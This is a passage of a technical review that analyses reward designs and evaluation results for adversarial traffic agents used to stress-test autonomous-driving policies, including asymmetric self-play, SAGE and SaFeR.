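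The jointly trained policies did better in ordinary traffic. With 50 autopilot cars on the map, the original policy completed 95% of the route in 23% of trials, and the policy with the longest joint training did so in 61%. But the original policy had never encountered another vehicle so, as with Sharif and Marijan's cars, the comparison does not show whether the improvement required training with an attacker or whether ordinary traffic would have been enough.

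### When a shared crash still earns a reward

A reward can penalize an attacker for crashing and still leave ramming as the attacker's best choice. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) want the attacker to make the tested car fail without crashing itself. But they give it 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only the attacker crashes.

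An attacker that can ram reliably gets a reward of 0.5 this way, as in the C/A = 0.5 row of the worked example in the first section. Luring the tested car into crashing alone gives a higher average reward only if it works more than half the time. Srinivasan and colleagues measure success by how much the tested policy's reward falls, which does not show how often their attacker rammed.

### Adding a driving-quality score

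Doreste and colleagues reward the attacker for driving well and, separately, for approaching and hitting the tested car. They used HighwayEnv, the lightweight simulator also used in STARS, rather than CARLA. Two cars share a two-lane road, with the attacker in front. An episode lasts at most 30 one-second steps and ends early if the cars collide or the tested car overtakes. The overtaking rule keeps the attacker from learning to hit the tested car from behind.

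The tested car trains with a driving-quality score:

quality = ν(0.4 · speed + 0.1 · right lane − 1 · collision)

The speed value rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The lane value is 1 if the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and the collision value is 1 if the car is in a collision and 0 otherwise. The function ν rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The attacker receives the same score, except that the collision weight is 0. At each step it also receives an adversarial reward, which takes one of three values:

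- −Δv − 0.01 if the attacker is faster than the tested car by Δv and so pulling away;
- otherwise, −1/3 of the difference in sideways speed, if there is one;
- otherwise, 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the cars.

A collision adds a bonus of one tenth of the reward collected during the episode. If the adversarial reward was not positive at every step, the bonus is based only on the driving-quality part.

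The two parts of the reward conflict by design. The attacker has to slow down to close the gap to a car behind it, which lowers its driving-quality score. Doreste and colleagues expect this conflict to discourage extreme attacks that no driver could avoid. However, the score measures only speed and lane choice, so cutting in does not lower it, and braking hard lowers it only through the lost speed.

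The printed formula also makes it hard to see why the attacker would crash. Successful attacks took about three steps on average, and a tenth of three steps' reward is at most about 0.5. If the attacker instead matched the tested car's speed at 30 m/s in the right lane, it could collect about 1 per step for the remaining 27 steps, which would total about 5 even with a discount factor of 0.8. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, or training did not find the behaviour with the highest reward. Doreste and colleagues describe the collision reward as large and do not discuss the discrepancy.

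### A better experiment with one comparison missing

Doreste and colleagues trained the attacker ten times and tested each version in ten runs of 2,000 episodes. The tested car crashed in 95% of episodes on average, and its crash rate ranged from 90% to 100% across the ten attackers. It crashed in 39% of episodes when the front car acted at random, and its crash rate rounded to 0.00 when the front car was an ordinary rule-based one. These repeated tests are much stronger evidence than a test of one attacker in 50 episodes, and here the tested car had trained with a car in front.

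The random driver was the only baseline for the attack. Doreste and colleagues did not train an attacker without the driving-quality score, so we can't tell whether the score made the crashes any fairer. Zhang and colleagues' highway rule would probably blame the attacker for one of the two illustrated crashes, in which the attacker changes into the tested car's lane and the tested car fails to slow down in time.

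The starting positions are also questionable. Doreste and colleagues give an initial separation of 0.5 to 2 metres. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 2 metres in 0.08 seconds, while the tested policy acts once a second. If metres is the correct unit, many episodes begin in a position that a careful driver would never have entered.

Doreste and colleagues retrained the tested policy ten times against their most successful attacker, and its crash rate fell to 0.00 each time. This is indirect evidence that the crashes were avoidable, at least against this attacker.

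That policy was to slow to the minimum speed and stay behind. The reward explains this. Thirty steps at 30 m/s in the right lane earn 30, and thirty steps at 20 m/s earn 22. A crash at the third step leaves at most 3. Driving fast is the better choice only if the probability p of such a crash satisfies

30(1 − p) + 3p > 22

which means p must be below about 30%. The attacker was far more dangerous than that. Overtaking was unattractive too, because it ended the episode and with it the flow of reward. In the 100 episodes for which Doreste and colleagues recorded speeds after retraining, the tested car never overtook. They acknowledge the cost in speed and suggest a smaller collision penalty, which they have not yet tried.

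### Comparing attackers in CARLA: the ScenGE evaluation

A more recent paper, *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), compares its own attack method, ScenGE, with five others in CARLA. All six methods started from the same eight traffic situations, such as a lane change or an unprotected left turn, with ten routes each. Each method generated ten scenarios per route, for a total of 800 per method. The tested cars used three policies trained by reinforcement learning.

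ScenGE creates scenarios with a language model and an optimiser instead of training an attacker through a reward. The language model reads traffic rules, driving-test questions and descriptions of common crashes, and writes a scenario with one dangerous road user. The optimiser then adjusts the paths of four background vehicles so that they crowd the tested car and block its view. During the test these vehicles follow these fixed paths, so they do not respond to the tested car.

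| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 0.401 | 0.807 |
| AdvSim | 0.417 | 0.821 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 0.440 | 0.802 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 0.493 | 0.817 |
| ChatScene | 0.751 | 0.571 |
| ScenGE | 0.820 | 0.472 |

Liu, Guo and colleagues summarise the result as an increase of 31.96%, which is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five. ScenGE leads the best of them, ChatScene, by 6.9 points, but ChatScene caused slightly more collisions in two of the eight situations.

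More attackers did not always cause more collisions. The collision rate was 80.3% with two adjusted vehicles, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the vehicles got in one another's way and that their odd behaviour made the tested car drive cautiously.

### What a collision rate leaves out

The ScenGE collision rate does not separate unavoidable crashes from avoidable ones, and neither do the plain collision counts that Xiao and colleagues criticise. This matters because ScenGE is designed to remove escape routes. In the illustrated case, a pedestrian steps out from a hidden position while one vehicle blocks the view and another occupies the next lane. Liu, Guo and colleagues say this leaves the tested car no safe way to evade. A developer needs to know whether the car should have been driving more slowly beforehand, but the study includes no measure of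 fault or avoidability.

Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5 on average, but these ratings don't show whether the crashes were avoidable. Retraining gives better evidence. After training on ScenGE scenarios from eight routes, one tested policy had a collision rate of 3.1% and a high overall driving score on the other two routes. If the new scenarios were as hard as the old ones, a better driver could probably have avoided most of the original crashes.

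A high collision rate may also be due more to the tested policies than to the attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a driving system based on a large vision-language model, in their scenarios. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on ordinary routes to 80.4 under the full attack, a modest drop given that repeated runs varied by several points. They don't report how often the three weaker policies collided on ordinary routes, so we don't know how many of the crashes the attack added.

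Crashes can also hide other failures. Cars in ScenGE scenarios ran fewer red lights than those facing four of the five other methods. This may be because they completed less than half of the route on average and so reached fewer traffic lights. That explanation is simpler than the one Liu, Guo and colleagues give, which is that ScenGE exposes deeper faults than rule-breaking.

A low collision rate can be just as misleading. In Sharif and Marijan's benchmark, two of the seven driving policies had no collisions and never left the road, but the speed records showed that both cars had stopped soon after the start and stayed there.

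## Asymmetric self-play: an attacker that must solve its own scenario

The attackers described so far don't have to show that a driver could have avoided the crashes they cause. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) builds this requirement into the reward. Its attacker earns the most reward when another policy crashes and the attacker can then drive that policy's car safely through the same situation.

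*Self-play* is training in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. In ordinary, or *symmetric*, self-play, all the cars have the same kind of goal. Zhang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto argue that such traffic becomes uneventful as the cars learn to cooperate. Their *asymmetric* version has two policies with different goals. The *teacher* drives the attackers, and the *student*, which takes the place of the tested policy, drives the other cars. Both policies learn throughout training.

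### The two rewards

Each round starts from a recorded traffic scene with N cars. The program randomly assigns some of them to the teacher as attackers and gives the rest, a set called S, to the student. It then simulates the scene twice. In the *mixed* run, the teacher drives the attackers and the student drives the cars in S. In the *teacher-only* run, the teacher drives all N cars. The rewards are

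R(teacher) = C(mixed, S) − C(teacher-only, N) + β · [I(teacher-only) + I(mixed)]

R(student) = −C(mixed, S) + β · I(mixed)

where C is the expected number of cars in the given set that collide, I measures realism and β is the weight of realism.

The first term rewards the teacher for each student-driven car that collides, and the student loses the same amount. The second term penalises the teacher for every collision in the run it drives alone, so it has to show that the scenario can be driven without a collision. The realism terms keep both policies close to recorded human driving.

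The printed definition of I has the wrong sign for this purpose. It averages −log p, where p is the probability of the run under human driving, so it would reward improbable behaviour. The paper's explanation and proof both require I to rise as driving becomes more humanlike, which means dropping the minus sign. In practice, the program penalises the distance between each simulated path and the recorded one, so a normal lane change lowers the reward if the recorded driver stayed in lane.

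This game is general-sum because, when we add the two rewards, the terms for the student's crashes cancel but the teacher's penalty and the realism terms remain.

Suppose one attacker faces one student-driven car, and we ignore realism. If the attacker rams the car in the teacher-only run, the collision counts twice in the reward, because both cars are among the N cars.

| Student's run | Teacher's run | Teacher's reward |
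|---|---|---|
| crash | no crash | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| crash | crash | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| no crash | no crash | 0 |
| no crash | crash | 0 − 2 = −2 |

An unavoidable ram earns the teacher less reward than leaving the student alone, even though the teacher is not penalized for damaging its own attacker in the mixed run. If the student crashes with probability q and the teacher with probability u, the attack is worthwhile only when q > 2u. Even an attack that always makes the student crash is therefore worthwhile only if the teacher crashes less than half the time.

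### One scenario, driven twice

For example, an attacker in the left lane moves in 15 m ahead of the student's car and brakes. The student reacts a second too late and hits it. The program then returns all the cars to their starting positions and puts the teacher in control of the student's car. The attacker repeats the same steering and acceleration commands, but the teacher starts to slow as soon as the attacker drifts towards the lane line, and stops without hitting it. The teacher receives 1 and the student −1, before any adjustment for realism.

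The student doesn't copy the teacher's escape. It learns only from its own reward, and the escape serves to score the teacher.

Replaying the attacker's commands in the second run stops the teacher from making the scenario easier for itself. Without replay, it could cut in very close in front of the student, leave plenty of room when its own car was behind, and collect the full reward for a crash that nobody could have avoided. The simulator moves each car using only that car's own commands, so the attacker follows exactly the same path in both runs. In a random half of the rounds the order is reversed, so the teacher drives the whole scene first and the attackers then repeat their commands against the student.

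However, a replayed attacker can't react to the new driver. If the teacher brakes early, the attacker still moves as though the car behind it were where the student had been. A solution that works against the recording might therefore fail against an attacker that reacts.

### Dividing the teacher into two players

The teacher has another unfair advantage. It receives information about which cars are attackers and which car each one targets, and the same network drives both the attacker and the car that has to escape. For example, the attacker could always wobble slightly before braking, and the network would recognize the wobble as a warning when driving the other car.

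Zhang and colleagues therefore split the teacher into an *adversary*, which drives the attackers, and a *demonstrator*, which drives the student's cars in the teacher-only run. Only the adversary knows the targets. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student, so the student could in principle learn to use any warning sign the demonstrator uses.

Having the demonstrator respond as the attack unfolds is a stricter check than searching for an escape path after the attack is complete, because such a search can use knowledge of what the attacker will do next.

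### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, the student passes every scenario that has a reasonably realistic solution.

The main step is that the student could copy the teacher. If the teacher drove better in its own run than the student drove in the mixed run, the student could raise its reward by adopting the teacher's policy, so the two would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, therefore,

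−C(teacher-only, N) + β · I(teacher-only) ≤ −C(mixed, S) + β · I(mixed)

Adding C(mixed, S) + β · I(mixed) to both sides turns the left side into the teacher's reward:

R(teacher) ≤ 2β · I(mixed)

Now suppose the student fails some scenario that has a realistic solution. If the teacher switched to this scenario, it would be rewarded for the student's crash, would not crash itself and would lose little realism. Switching would therefore raise its reward above the limit given earlier, which again contradicts the equilibrium.

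"Reasonably realistic" has a precise meaning here. The student may still crash if every solution is less probable than the crash by at least 1/β in log-probability. With β = 0.5, that means at least e², or about 7, times less probable. The theorem also covers only scenarios in which the student's failing run is more realistic than the mixed runs at equilibrium, by at least 1/(2β). It therefore doesn't cover an attack that is less realistic than the ones the teacher already uses.

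The proof assumes that the policies can represent any behaviour and that training reaches an exact equilibrium. Real networks can represent only some behaviours, and training can stall before the teacher finds a scenario the student would fail. The proof also doesn't cover two changes made in the program, which replaces the collision count with a smooth measure of how far cars overlap and rewards attackers for approaching their targets. The copying step requires the student to have the same information as the policy it copies, which is a good reason to use a separate demonstrator.

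### Crash rates in ordinary and dangerous traffic

The experiments used a set of more than 1,000 highway recordings and the public Argoverse 2 set of 250,000 recorded urban scenes. A third set, Safety, contains just over 100 hand-designed highway scenarios, such as aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking. The policies tested on Safety had trained only on the highway recordings and on attacks that started from those recordings. The table gives collision rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

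| Training method | Safety | Highway | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 40.41 | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| TrafficSim: imitation plus a collision penalty | 26.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Symmetric self-play | 13.65 | 0.99 | 8.12 |
| Extra training on difficult recordings | 27.75 | 4.34 | 2.02 |
| KING: adversarial search | 12.65 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

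Asymmetric self-play had the lowest rate on all three sets. It also stayed close to human driving. On the highway, its final positions were about as far from the recorded ones (5.76) as the imitation policy's were (5.70), while symmetric self-play's were much further away (20.2).

KING, which searches each scene separately for paths that cause a crash, came closest on Safety. In this comparison KING also stayed near the recordings and had to find a collision-free solution for each crash, so the result does not simply show that solvable attacks beat unsolvable ones. The lead on Safety is four or five scenarios in a hundred, and KING's rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 points between training runs. The difference is clearer in ordinary highway traffic.

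Zhang and colleagues suggest that KING's attacks were less realistic, or that KING, which searches each scene separately, got stuck on poor solutions that a teacher learns to avoid over many scenes.

A planner that knew the exact positions and future plans of the other cars had no collisions in the Safety scenarios, so all of them were solvable by at least one driver. The student's remaining 8% is therefore a gap between this trained policy and one that passes every solvable scenario.

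### When unfair attacks gave fewer crashes

The results of experiments that remove parts of the method are less clear-cut than the main result. The full method scores 8.78% on Safety in these experiments and 8.16% in the main table, presumably because the figures come from different training runs.

| Version of the method | Highway | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neither solvability nor realism | 2.48 | 16.37 |
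| Solvability only | 2.33 | 18.62 |
| Realism only | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| Both, without replay or a separate demonstrator | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Both, with a separate demonstrator only | 0.09 | 12.4 |
| Both, with replay only | 0.07 | 12.4 |
| Full method | 0.00 | 8.78 |

Students trained without the solvability term, or without the two devices that make it fair, crashed far less on Safety than the full method's student. Zhang and colleagues explain that extremely difficult attacks made these students overcautious. Without the solvability term, the student swerved and braked needlessly in ordinary traffic and crashed more often there. Without the two devices, the teacher overestimated how solvable its scenarios were, which had a similar effect on the student.

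Which student is safer depends on how common dangerous situations are. Suppose a fraction x of driving resembles Safety and the rest resembles the highway recordings. The version without either fairness device crashes at a rate of 0.29(1 − x) + 1.3x, and the full method at 8.78x. These rates are equal when x is about 0.037, so the full method crashes less often if fewer than about one in 27 scenes are dangerous, which is likely on real roads. This estimate is rough because the highway figure covers every car in a scene and the Safety figure covers one.

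The solvability term helped little without realism. A teacher can satisfy the term with bizarre scenarios that it has learned to survive, and the student gains little from practising them.

### Transfer to cars that drive from LiDAR

Simulating a car's sensors takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained the teacher in a simple simulator that represents cars by their positions and speeds. They then used the teacher, without retraining, to create training data for two driving systems that rely on LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. One system detects other road users as boxes, and the other estimates which parts of the road are occupied without identifying separate objects.

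The teacher attacked the planner that had perfect information, not these systems directly. A simulator generated the LiDAR readings, and the systems learned to imitate the planner. The table shows how often they then reached the goal without a collision or traffic violation on Safety, and how often they collided.

| Training data | Boxes: success | Boxes: collisions | Occupancy: success | Occupancy: collisions |
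|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway recordings | 40.2% | 58.3% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Traffic driven by the imitation policy | 45.6% | 59.7% | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| KING's attacks | 83.1% | 6.2% | 38.7% | 50.9% |
| The teacher's attacks | 92.6% | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| The Safety scenarios themselves | 80.1% | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |

Training on the teacher's attacks eliminated collisions for both systems, while training on KING's hardly helped the occupancy system. But the teacher's attacks also made the occupancy system slow. In ordinary highway traffic it covered an average distance of 300, compared with 483 for the planner it imitated and 467 after training on KING's attacks. Training on the Safety scenarios slowed it about as much (297), so the cause is probably training on dangerous scenes in general rather than this teacher in particular. Doreste and colleagues' retrained car also avoided crashes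 by slowing down.

The results show that the teacher's scenarios are useful for training. They are weaker evidence of its value as a test, because Zhang and colleagues evaluate the scenarios by what the two systems learned, not by how often an unfamiliar policy crashed in them. When they froze the student in the simple simulator, the teacher got steadily better at exploiting it, which is what an engineer testing finished software would want. But the teacher's own driving ended up worse than when the student kept improving, which makes the teacher a less reliable check on whether a scenario is solvable.

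The evidence also depends heavily on the group's own set-up. Argoverse 2 is the only data set identified as public, and the group adapted all the competing methods to its own network and simulator. The Safety scenarios include the kinds of cut-ins and hard braking that a teacher rewarded for collisions is likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control which types of scenario the teacher finds, and that it is designed to find only collisions.

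### Solvable by whom?

A scenario counts as solvable if the teacher itself can solve it. Early in training the teacher drives badly, so it loses reward for scenarios that an ordinary driver would handle easily, and learns to avoid them. A fixed reference driver, such as the careful and competent one that Xiao and colleagues use, would apply the same standard throughout training.

The teacher's success can also overstate how solvable a scenario is for the tested car. The teacher drives all the cars in its own run, so its escape may depend on a second car making room, and the tested car wouldn't have that option in traffic that doesn't cooperate. The teacher in the simple simulator also receives exact positions, while a car with LiDAR may not see a vehicle hidden behind a truck.

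*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with expert drivers in CARLA. These experts react to road users that the learning policy can't see, so the policy can't learn from their example. They also know the exact speeds of other vehicles, so they can pass safely with margins that would be dangerous for a car relying on noisy sensors.

A fixed expert doesn't solve this problem if it has too much information. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) count an attack as solvable if a rule-based expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The expert has access to where the other vehicles are about to go. The researchers used its results to train a model that generates attackers' paths to favor solvable paths over unsolvable ones. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, out of about 15,000, while the shortest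 time-to-collision still averaged about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks were about as close as before. But the same expert was used to train the model and to evaluate it, and some of the scenarios it passed may be solvable only with advance information about the other vehicles' movements.

Other designs don't require any policy to show that the student could have escaped. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a teacher in CARLA whose cars range from helpful to hostile. Traffic becomes more hostile when the student's success rate exceeds 75% of episodes and easier when it falls below 25%. Each car is also rewarded for its own driving, but at the most hostile setting, the reward for a car 5 m from the student gives the attack about 15 times as much weight as the car's own driving.

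In traffic controlled by CARLA's ordinary rules, the student trained this way crashed in 21% of episodes, compared with 3% for a student trained only in ordinary traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues describe their student as safer there, which these figures contradict. Their student drove faster and never timed out, while the other often waited for the junction to clear and timed out in 18% of episodes. Under the most hostile traffic, the two crashed almost equally often (58% and 59%). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing solvability check, but it shows that even when difficulty is adjusted to the student's success rate, the student's driving in normal traffic still has to be measured.

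### Can ordinary self-play do the same job?

One argument for a separate attacker is that symmetric self-play becomes uneventful. The comparison above is weak evidence for this, because the symmetric policy learned from a hand-written reward and had no realism term. Its higher crash rates may have had little to do with the lack of an attacker.

Much larger experiments have since produced strong drivers without an attacker. The best known is Gigaflow (2025), which trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). By comparison, the asymmetric highway policy trained on about 320,000 ten-second scenes, or roughly 900 hours. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites another symmetric experiment, on thousands of recorded scenes, in which cars reached their goals over 99% of the time with few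 collisions. *TerraZero* (2026) presents self-play as a way to generate the varied, challenging situations that recordings lack, contrary to the claim that self-play runs out of them.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, however, tested symmetric policies during training runs of up to 100 billion agent steps, both among similar policies and in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. More training did not close the gap in at-fault crashes between the two kinds of traffic. This fits the concern that copies of a policy become used to one another. Gigaflow addressed that concern by varying the cars' rewards so that they drove in different styles, which suggests that varied traffic can partly substitute for an attacker.

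Other groups have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach but did not match its performance, partly because the policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a policy on a single car with training it on up to ten other vehicles as well. Self-play brought no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

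*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) indirectly supports the transfer result. It compares a driving system trained through self-play with one trained to imitate recorded experts. In one illustrated case, where the car starts near the edge of the road, the self-play system slows down and steers back, while the imitation system drifts off. Self-play often puts cars in such positions and expert recordings rarely contain them, so self-play without an attacker can also produce useful rare situations.

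Later work agrees most with Zhang and colleagues about realism. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, report that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among the cars but not with people. They correct this by using only 30 minutes of human driving data to keep the policy close to human behaviour while it learns to reach its goals safely. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards cars for driving the way a large model of human traffic predicts. Either method could give the teacher in asymmetric self-play a broader standard of normal driving than the single recorded path it has to stay near.

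## SAGE and SaFeR: balancing attack, realism and feasibility when scenarios are generated

The rewards described so far fix the balance between attack and restraint before training starts. If the attacker is too cautious or too erratic, an engineer has to change a weight and retrain it. The right weight also depends on the purpose. A final stress test may need extreme behaviour, whereas a driving policy in training needs hazards it could plausibly meet. As the worked example in the first section showed, a weight that suits one version of the tested policy may also not suit the next.

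*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a generator that gives one vehicle in a recorded traffic scene a more dangerous path and lets the user set the balance after training. *SaFeR* also changes one vehicle in a recorded scene, but it limits that vehicle to likely movements and picks the most dangerous of those that still leave the tested car a way to avoid a collision.

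These systems generate trajectories, but the attacker doesn't always react to the tested car. SAGE's attacker follows its path to the end whatever the tested car does, while SaFeR's chooses a new movement every half-second, so it can respond.

### How SAGE scores a path

SAGE builds on DenseTNT, a network trained on recorded driving to predict where a vehicle will go. For each scene, the network proposes 32 paths for the attacker, each lasting nine seconds. The program compares them with the path the tested car took when it drove the unmodified scene. The adversarial reward is

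- 10(1 − t/T) if the two vehicles would collide at time t, where T is nine seconds;
- exp(−0.2d) if they would not, where d is the smallest distance between their centres.

A collision after three seconds therefore scores 6.7, and a near miss at three metres scores 0.55. Nie and colleagues reward early collisions more because they are usually more critical and harder to avoid. This is questionable for a fair test, since an early collision leaves the tested car less time to react. The reward also does not depend on who caused the collision.

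The realism penalty uses a smooth function that stays near zero while a quantity x is well below its limit and then rises steadily:

S(x, limit) = log(1 + exp(|x| − limit))

The first part of the penalty concerns the vehicle's motion. It is the average over all time steps of

5 · [S(acceleration, 7) + S(sideways acceleration, 6) + S(turn rate, 0.8)]

with accelerations in m/s² and the turn rate in radians per second. The second part concerns odd behaviour:

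5 · S(total change of heading, π) + 3 · average of (turn rate / speed)

It discourages turning through more than half a circle and spinning on the spot, which some earlier generators produced. Even a car driving straight at constant speed gets about 1.9 for the first part and 0.2 for the second, because S never reaches zero.

These limits are generous, and neither part of the penalty covers traffic rules, so a driver who runs a red light smoothly gets no extra penalty. Most of the resemblance to human driving has to come from DenseTNT, and SAGE's training discourages large departures from what that network would propose.

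### Staying on the map as a condition

A path must also stay inside the road edges and avoid the other vehicles in the scene. Nie and colleagues treat this as a condition rather than a third penalty, because in a weighted sum a path across the pavement could still be chosen if its attack score were high enough.

Training on comparisons enforces the map condition. The program sorts the 32 paths into pairs and adjusts the network to make the better path of each pair more likely. A path that meets the map condition always ranks above one that doesn't. If both meet it, the path with the better balance of attack and realism ranks higher, provided their scores differ by more than 0.2.

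The published map scores are consistent with a count over 369 scenarios that gives 50 points for each line crossing and 10 for each collision with another object. If they were calculated this way, the most aggressive attacker crossed a line 86 times when trained without a map rule, 11 times when the rule was a weighted penalty and 8 times when it was a condition. Its collisions with other objects fell from 142 to 43 with the penalty and 27 with the condition. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a map rule, whichever form it took.

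### Two experts and a choice between them

Nie and colleagues train two copies of DenseTNT, which they call experts. Both learn from the score

w · (adversarial reward) − (1 − w) · (realism penalty)

but w is 0.9 for the adversarial expert and 0.1 for the realism expert.

Suppose one path leads to a collision after 4.5 seconds, which scores 5, and another passes the tested car at three metres, which scores 0.55, a difference of 4.45. Under the adversarial expert's weights, the colliding path is better unless it adds more than 0.9 × 4.45/0.1, or about 40, to the realism penalty. Under the realism expert's weights, the limit is 0.1 × 4.45/0.9, or about 0.5. One second of braking at 7 m/s² adds about 0.4, so even the realism expert's weights can favour braking hard if that produces a crash.

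At test time, the user picks a number λ between 0 and 1, and the program mixes the two networks parameter by parameter:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ(realism) + λ · θ(adversarial)

The mixed network proposes a new set of paths, and the program selects the one that scores best under the user's weight for the attack. The user's preference therefore affects both which paths are proposed and which one the attacker follows, with no further training needed.

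Both experts start from the same trained network and change only moderately, so networks made by mixing their parameters also work well. Researchers call this *linear mode connectivity*. Mixing the parameters of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network. Nie and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, where both scores fall off quadratically and equally fast around their best parameters, mixing gives the optimal network for any user weight μ from 0.1 to 0.9. The right mixture is λ = (μ − 0.1)/0.8, so a user who wants a weight of 0.7 should set λ to 0.75. Real networks don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the measured results matter more than the proof.

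### The trade-off in numbers

The table shows how often the attack caused a collision in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, at three settings. The replayed car repeats its recorded path and cannot react. The other three tested policies are the Intelligent Driver Model, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a rule-based expert that predicts collisions and slows down. CAT is an earlier method that picks the DenseTNT path most likely to hit the tested car.

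| Weight on attack | Behaviour penalty (replayed car) | Replayed car | Intelligent Driver Model | Learned policy | Rule-based expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, 0 | 0.33 | 16.3% | 13.9% | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| SAGE, 0.5 | 0.48 | 50.4% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| SAGE, 1 | 1.43 | 76.2% | 33.5% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| CAT | 8.94 | 94.9% | 43.5% | 30.3% | 18.2% |

Against the replayed car, moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the success rate by 34 percentage points and the behaviour penalty by only 0.15. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds another 26 points of success but raises the penalty by 0.95. A user who wants many plausible attacks would therefore stay near 0.5.

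This advice holds less well for tested cars that react. For the learned policy, the first half of the range adds only 2.5 points. Even at full strength, SAGE causes collisions with the reacting cars in at most a third of scenarios. The program plans each path against an earlier run, so the attacker may miss if the tested car brakes sooner than it did in that run. A failed attack can therefore mean either that the tested car drove well or that the plan was out of date. Nie and colleagues also don't report how often the reacting cars collide without an attack, so the low figures are hard to interpret.

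Mixing doesn't seem to find better attacks than training a model for one setting. A single model trained with attack and realism weights in the ratio 3 to 7 caused collisions in 50.7% of scenarios with a behaviour penalty of 0.44, almost the same as SAGE's middle setting. But SAGE avoids training a new model for each setting.

### How SaFeR shifts normal traffic towards danger

*SaFeR* starts with a model of normal traffic, trained on recorded driving from Waymo. The model breaks a vehicle's motion into short movements, each combining one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turn rates, for 3,969 possible movements. It estimates how probable each movement is from the map and the recent motion of nearby vehicles.

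To create an attacker, the program takes over one background vehicle and repeats three steps twice a second:

1. It keeps the 20 most probable movements and discards the rest.
2. It checks which of these would still leave the tested car able to avoid a crash.
3. Among those, it chooses the movement that brings the attacker closest to the tested car.

If none of the 20 leaves a way out, it picks the one it estimates comes closest to doing so. In the illustrated scenes, the attacker cuts in from the next lane, does not give way at a junction, or pulls out of a parking space.

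The limit of 20 movements keeps the attacker from making an extreme movement in a single step, but it selects movements by rank and sets no minimum probability. When the model is nearly certain that a driver will continue straight ahead, the twentieth most probable movement may be very unlikely. An attacker that makes a slightly unusual choice every half-second can also end up on a path that hardly any driver would take.

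### The region from which a crash can still be avoided

The second step relies on a quantity V, defined for each combination of the two cars' positions and motions. Let h be −1 while the gap between the cars is more than 0.3 and 16 when it is not. Then

V = the minimum, over all ways the tested car could drive, of the largest h that would occur

If V is 0 or less, the tested car has at least one way of driving that keeps the gap open. All such situations form the *largest feasible region*. The faster the attacker approaches, the smaller this region becomes.

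A neural network learns V from stored interactions, because running the tested policy would show only whether that policy escapes, not whether a better one could. The 300,000 interactions come from two driving models that faced normal traffic, one of which also faced an existing attacker. During training, an error counts four times as much when the outcome was safer than the network had estimated, which pulls the estimate towards what the more successful drivers achieved.

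The estimate leaves out the road and other vehicles, because V depends only on the two cars and h measures only the distance between them. An escape would count as a success even if it took the tested car off the road or into a third vehicle. The stored interactions come from models that mostly stay on the road, which probably limits the problem but does not remove it.

### SaFeR's results

The tested car replayed its recorded path when the collision rate was measured, but for the solution rate it was driven by a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner, which could react. The divergences measure how much the attacker's speeds and accelerations differ from recorded ones, so lower values mean a closer match. The table gives the results for 1,000 Waymo scenes, averaged over ten runs, with four other generators for comparison.

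| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

On 1,000 scenes from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, the collision rate was 75.7% and the solution rate 80.1%.

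The 76.1% was measured against a replayed car, which cannot brake, so it is not a failure rate for driving software. DiffusionPlanner failed to solve only 13.5% of the Waymo scenes. The solution rate does not directly measure feasibility either, since the collision in an unsolved scene may be unavoidable or the scene may just be too hard for this planner. DiffusionPlanner also drove in a third of the interactions from which the network learned V, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the method.

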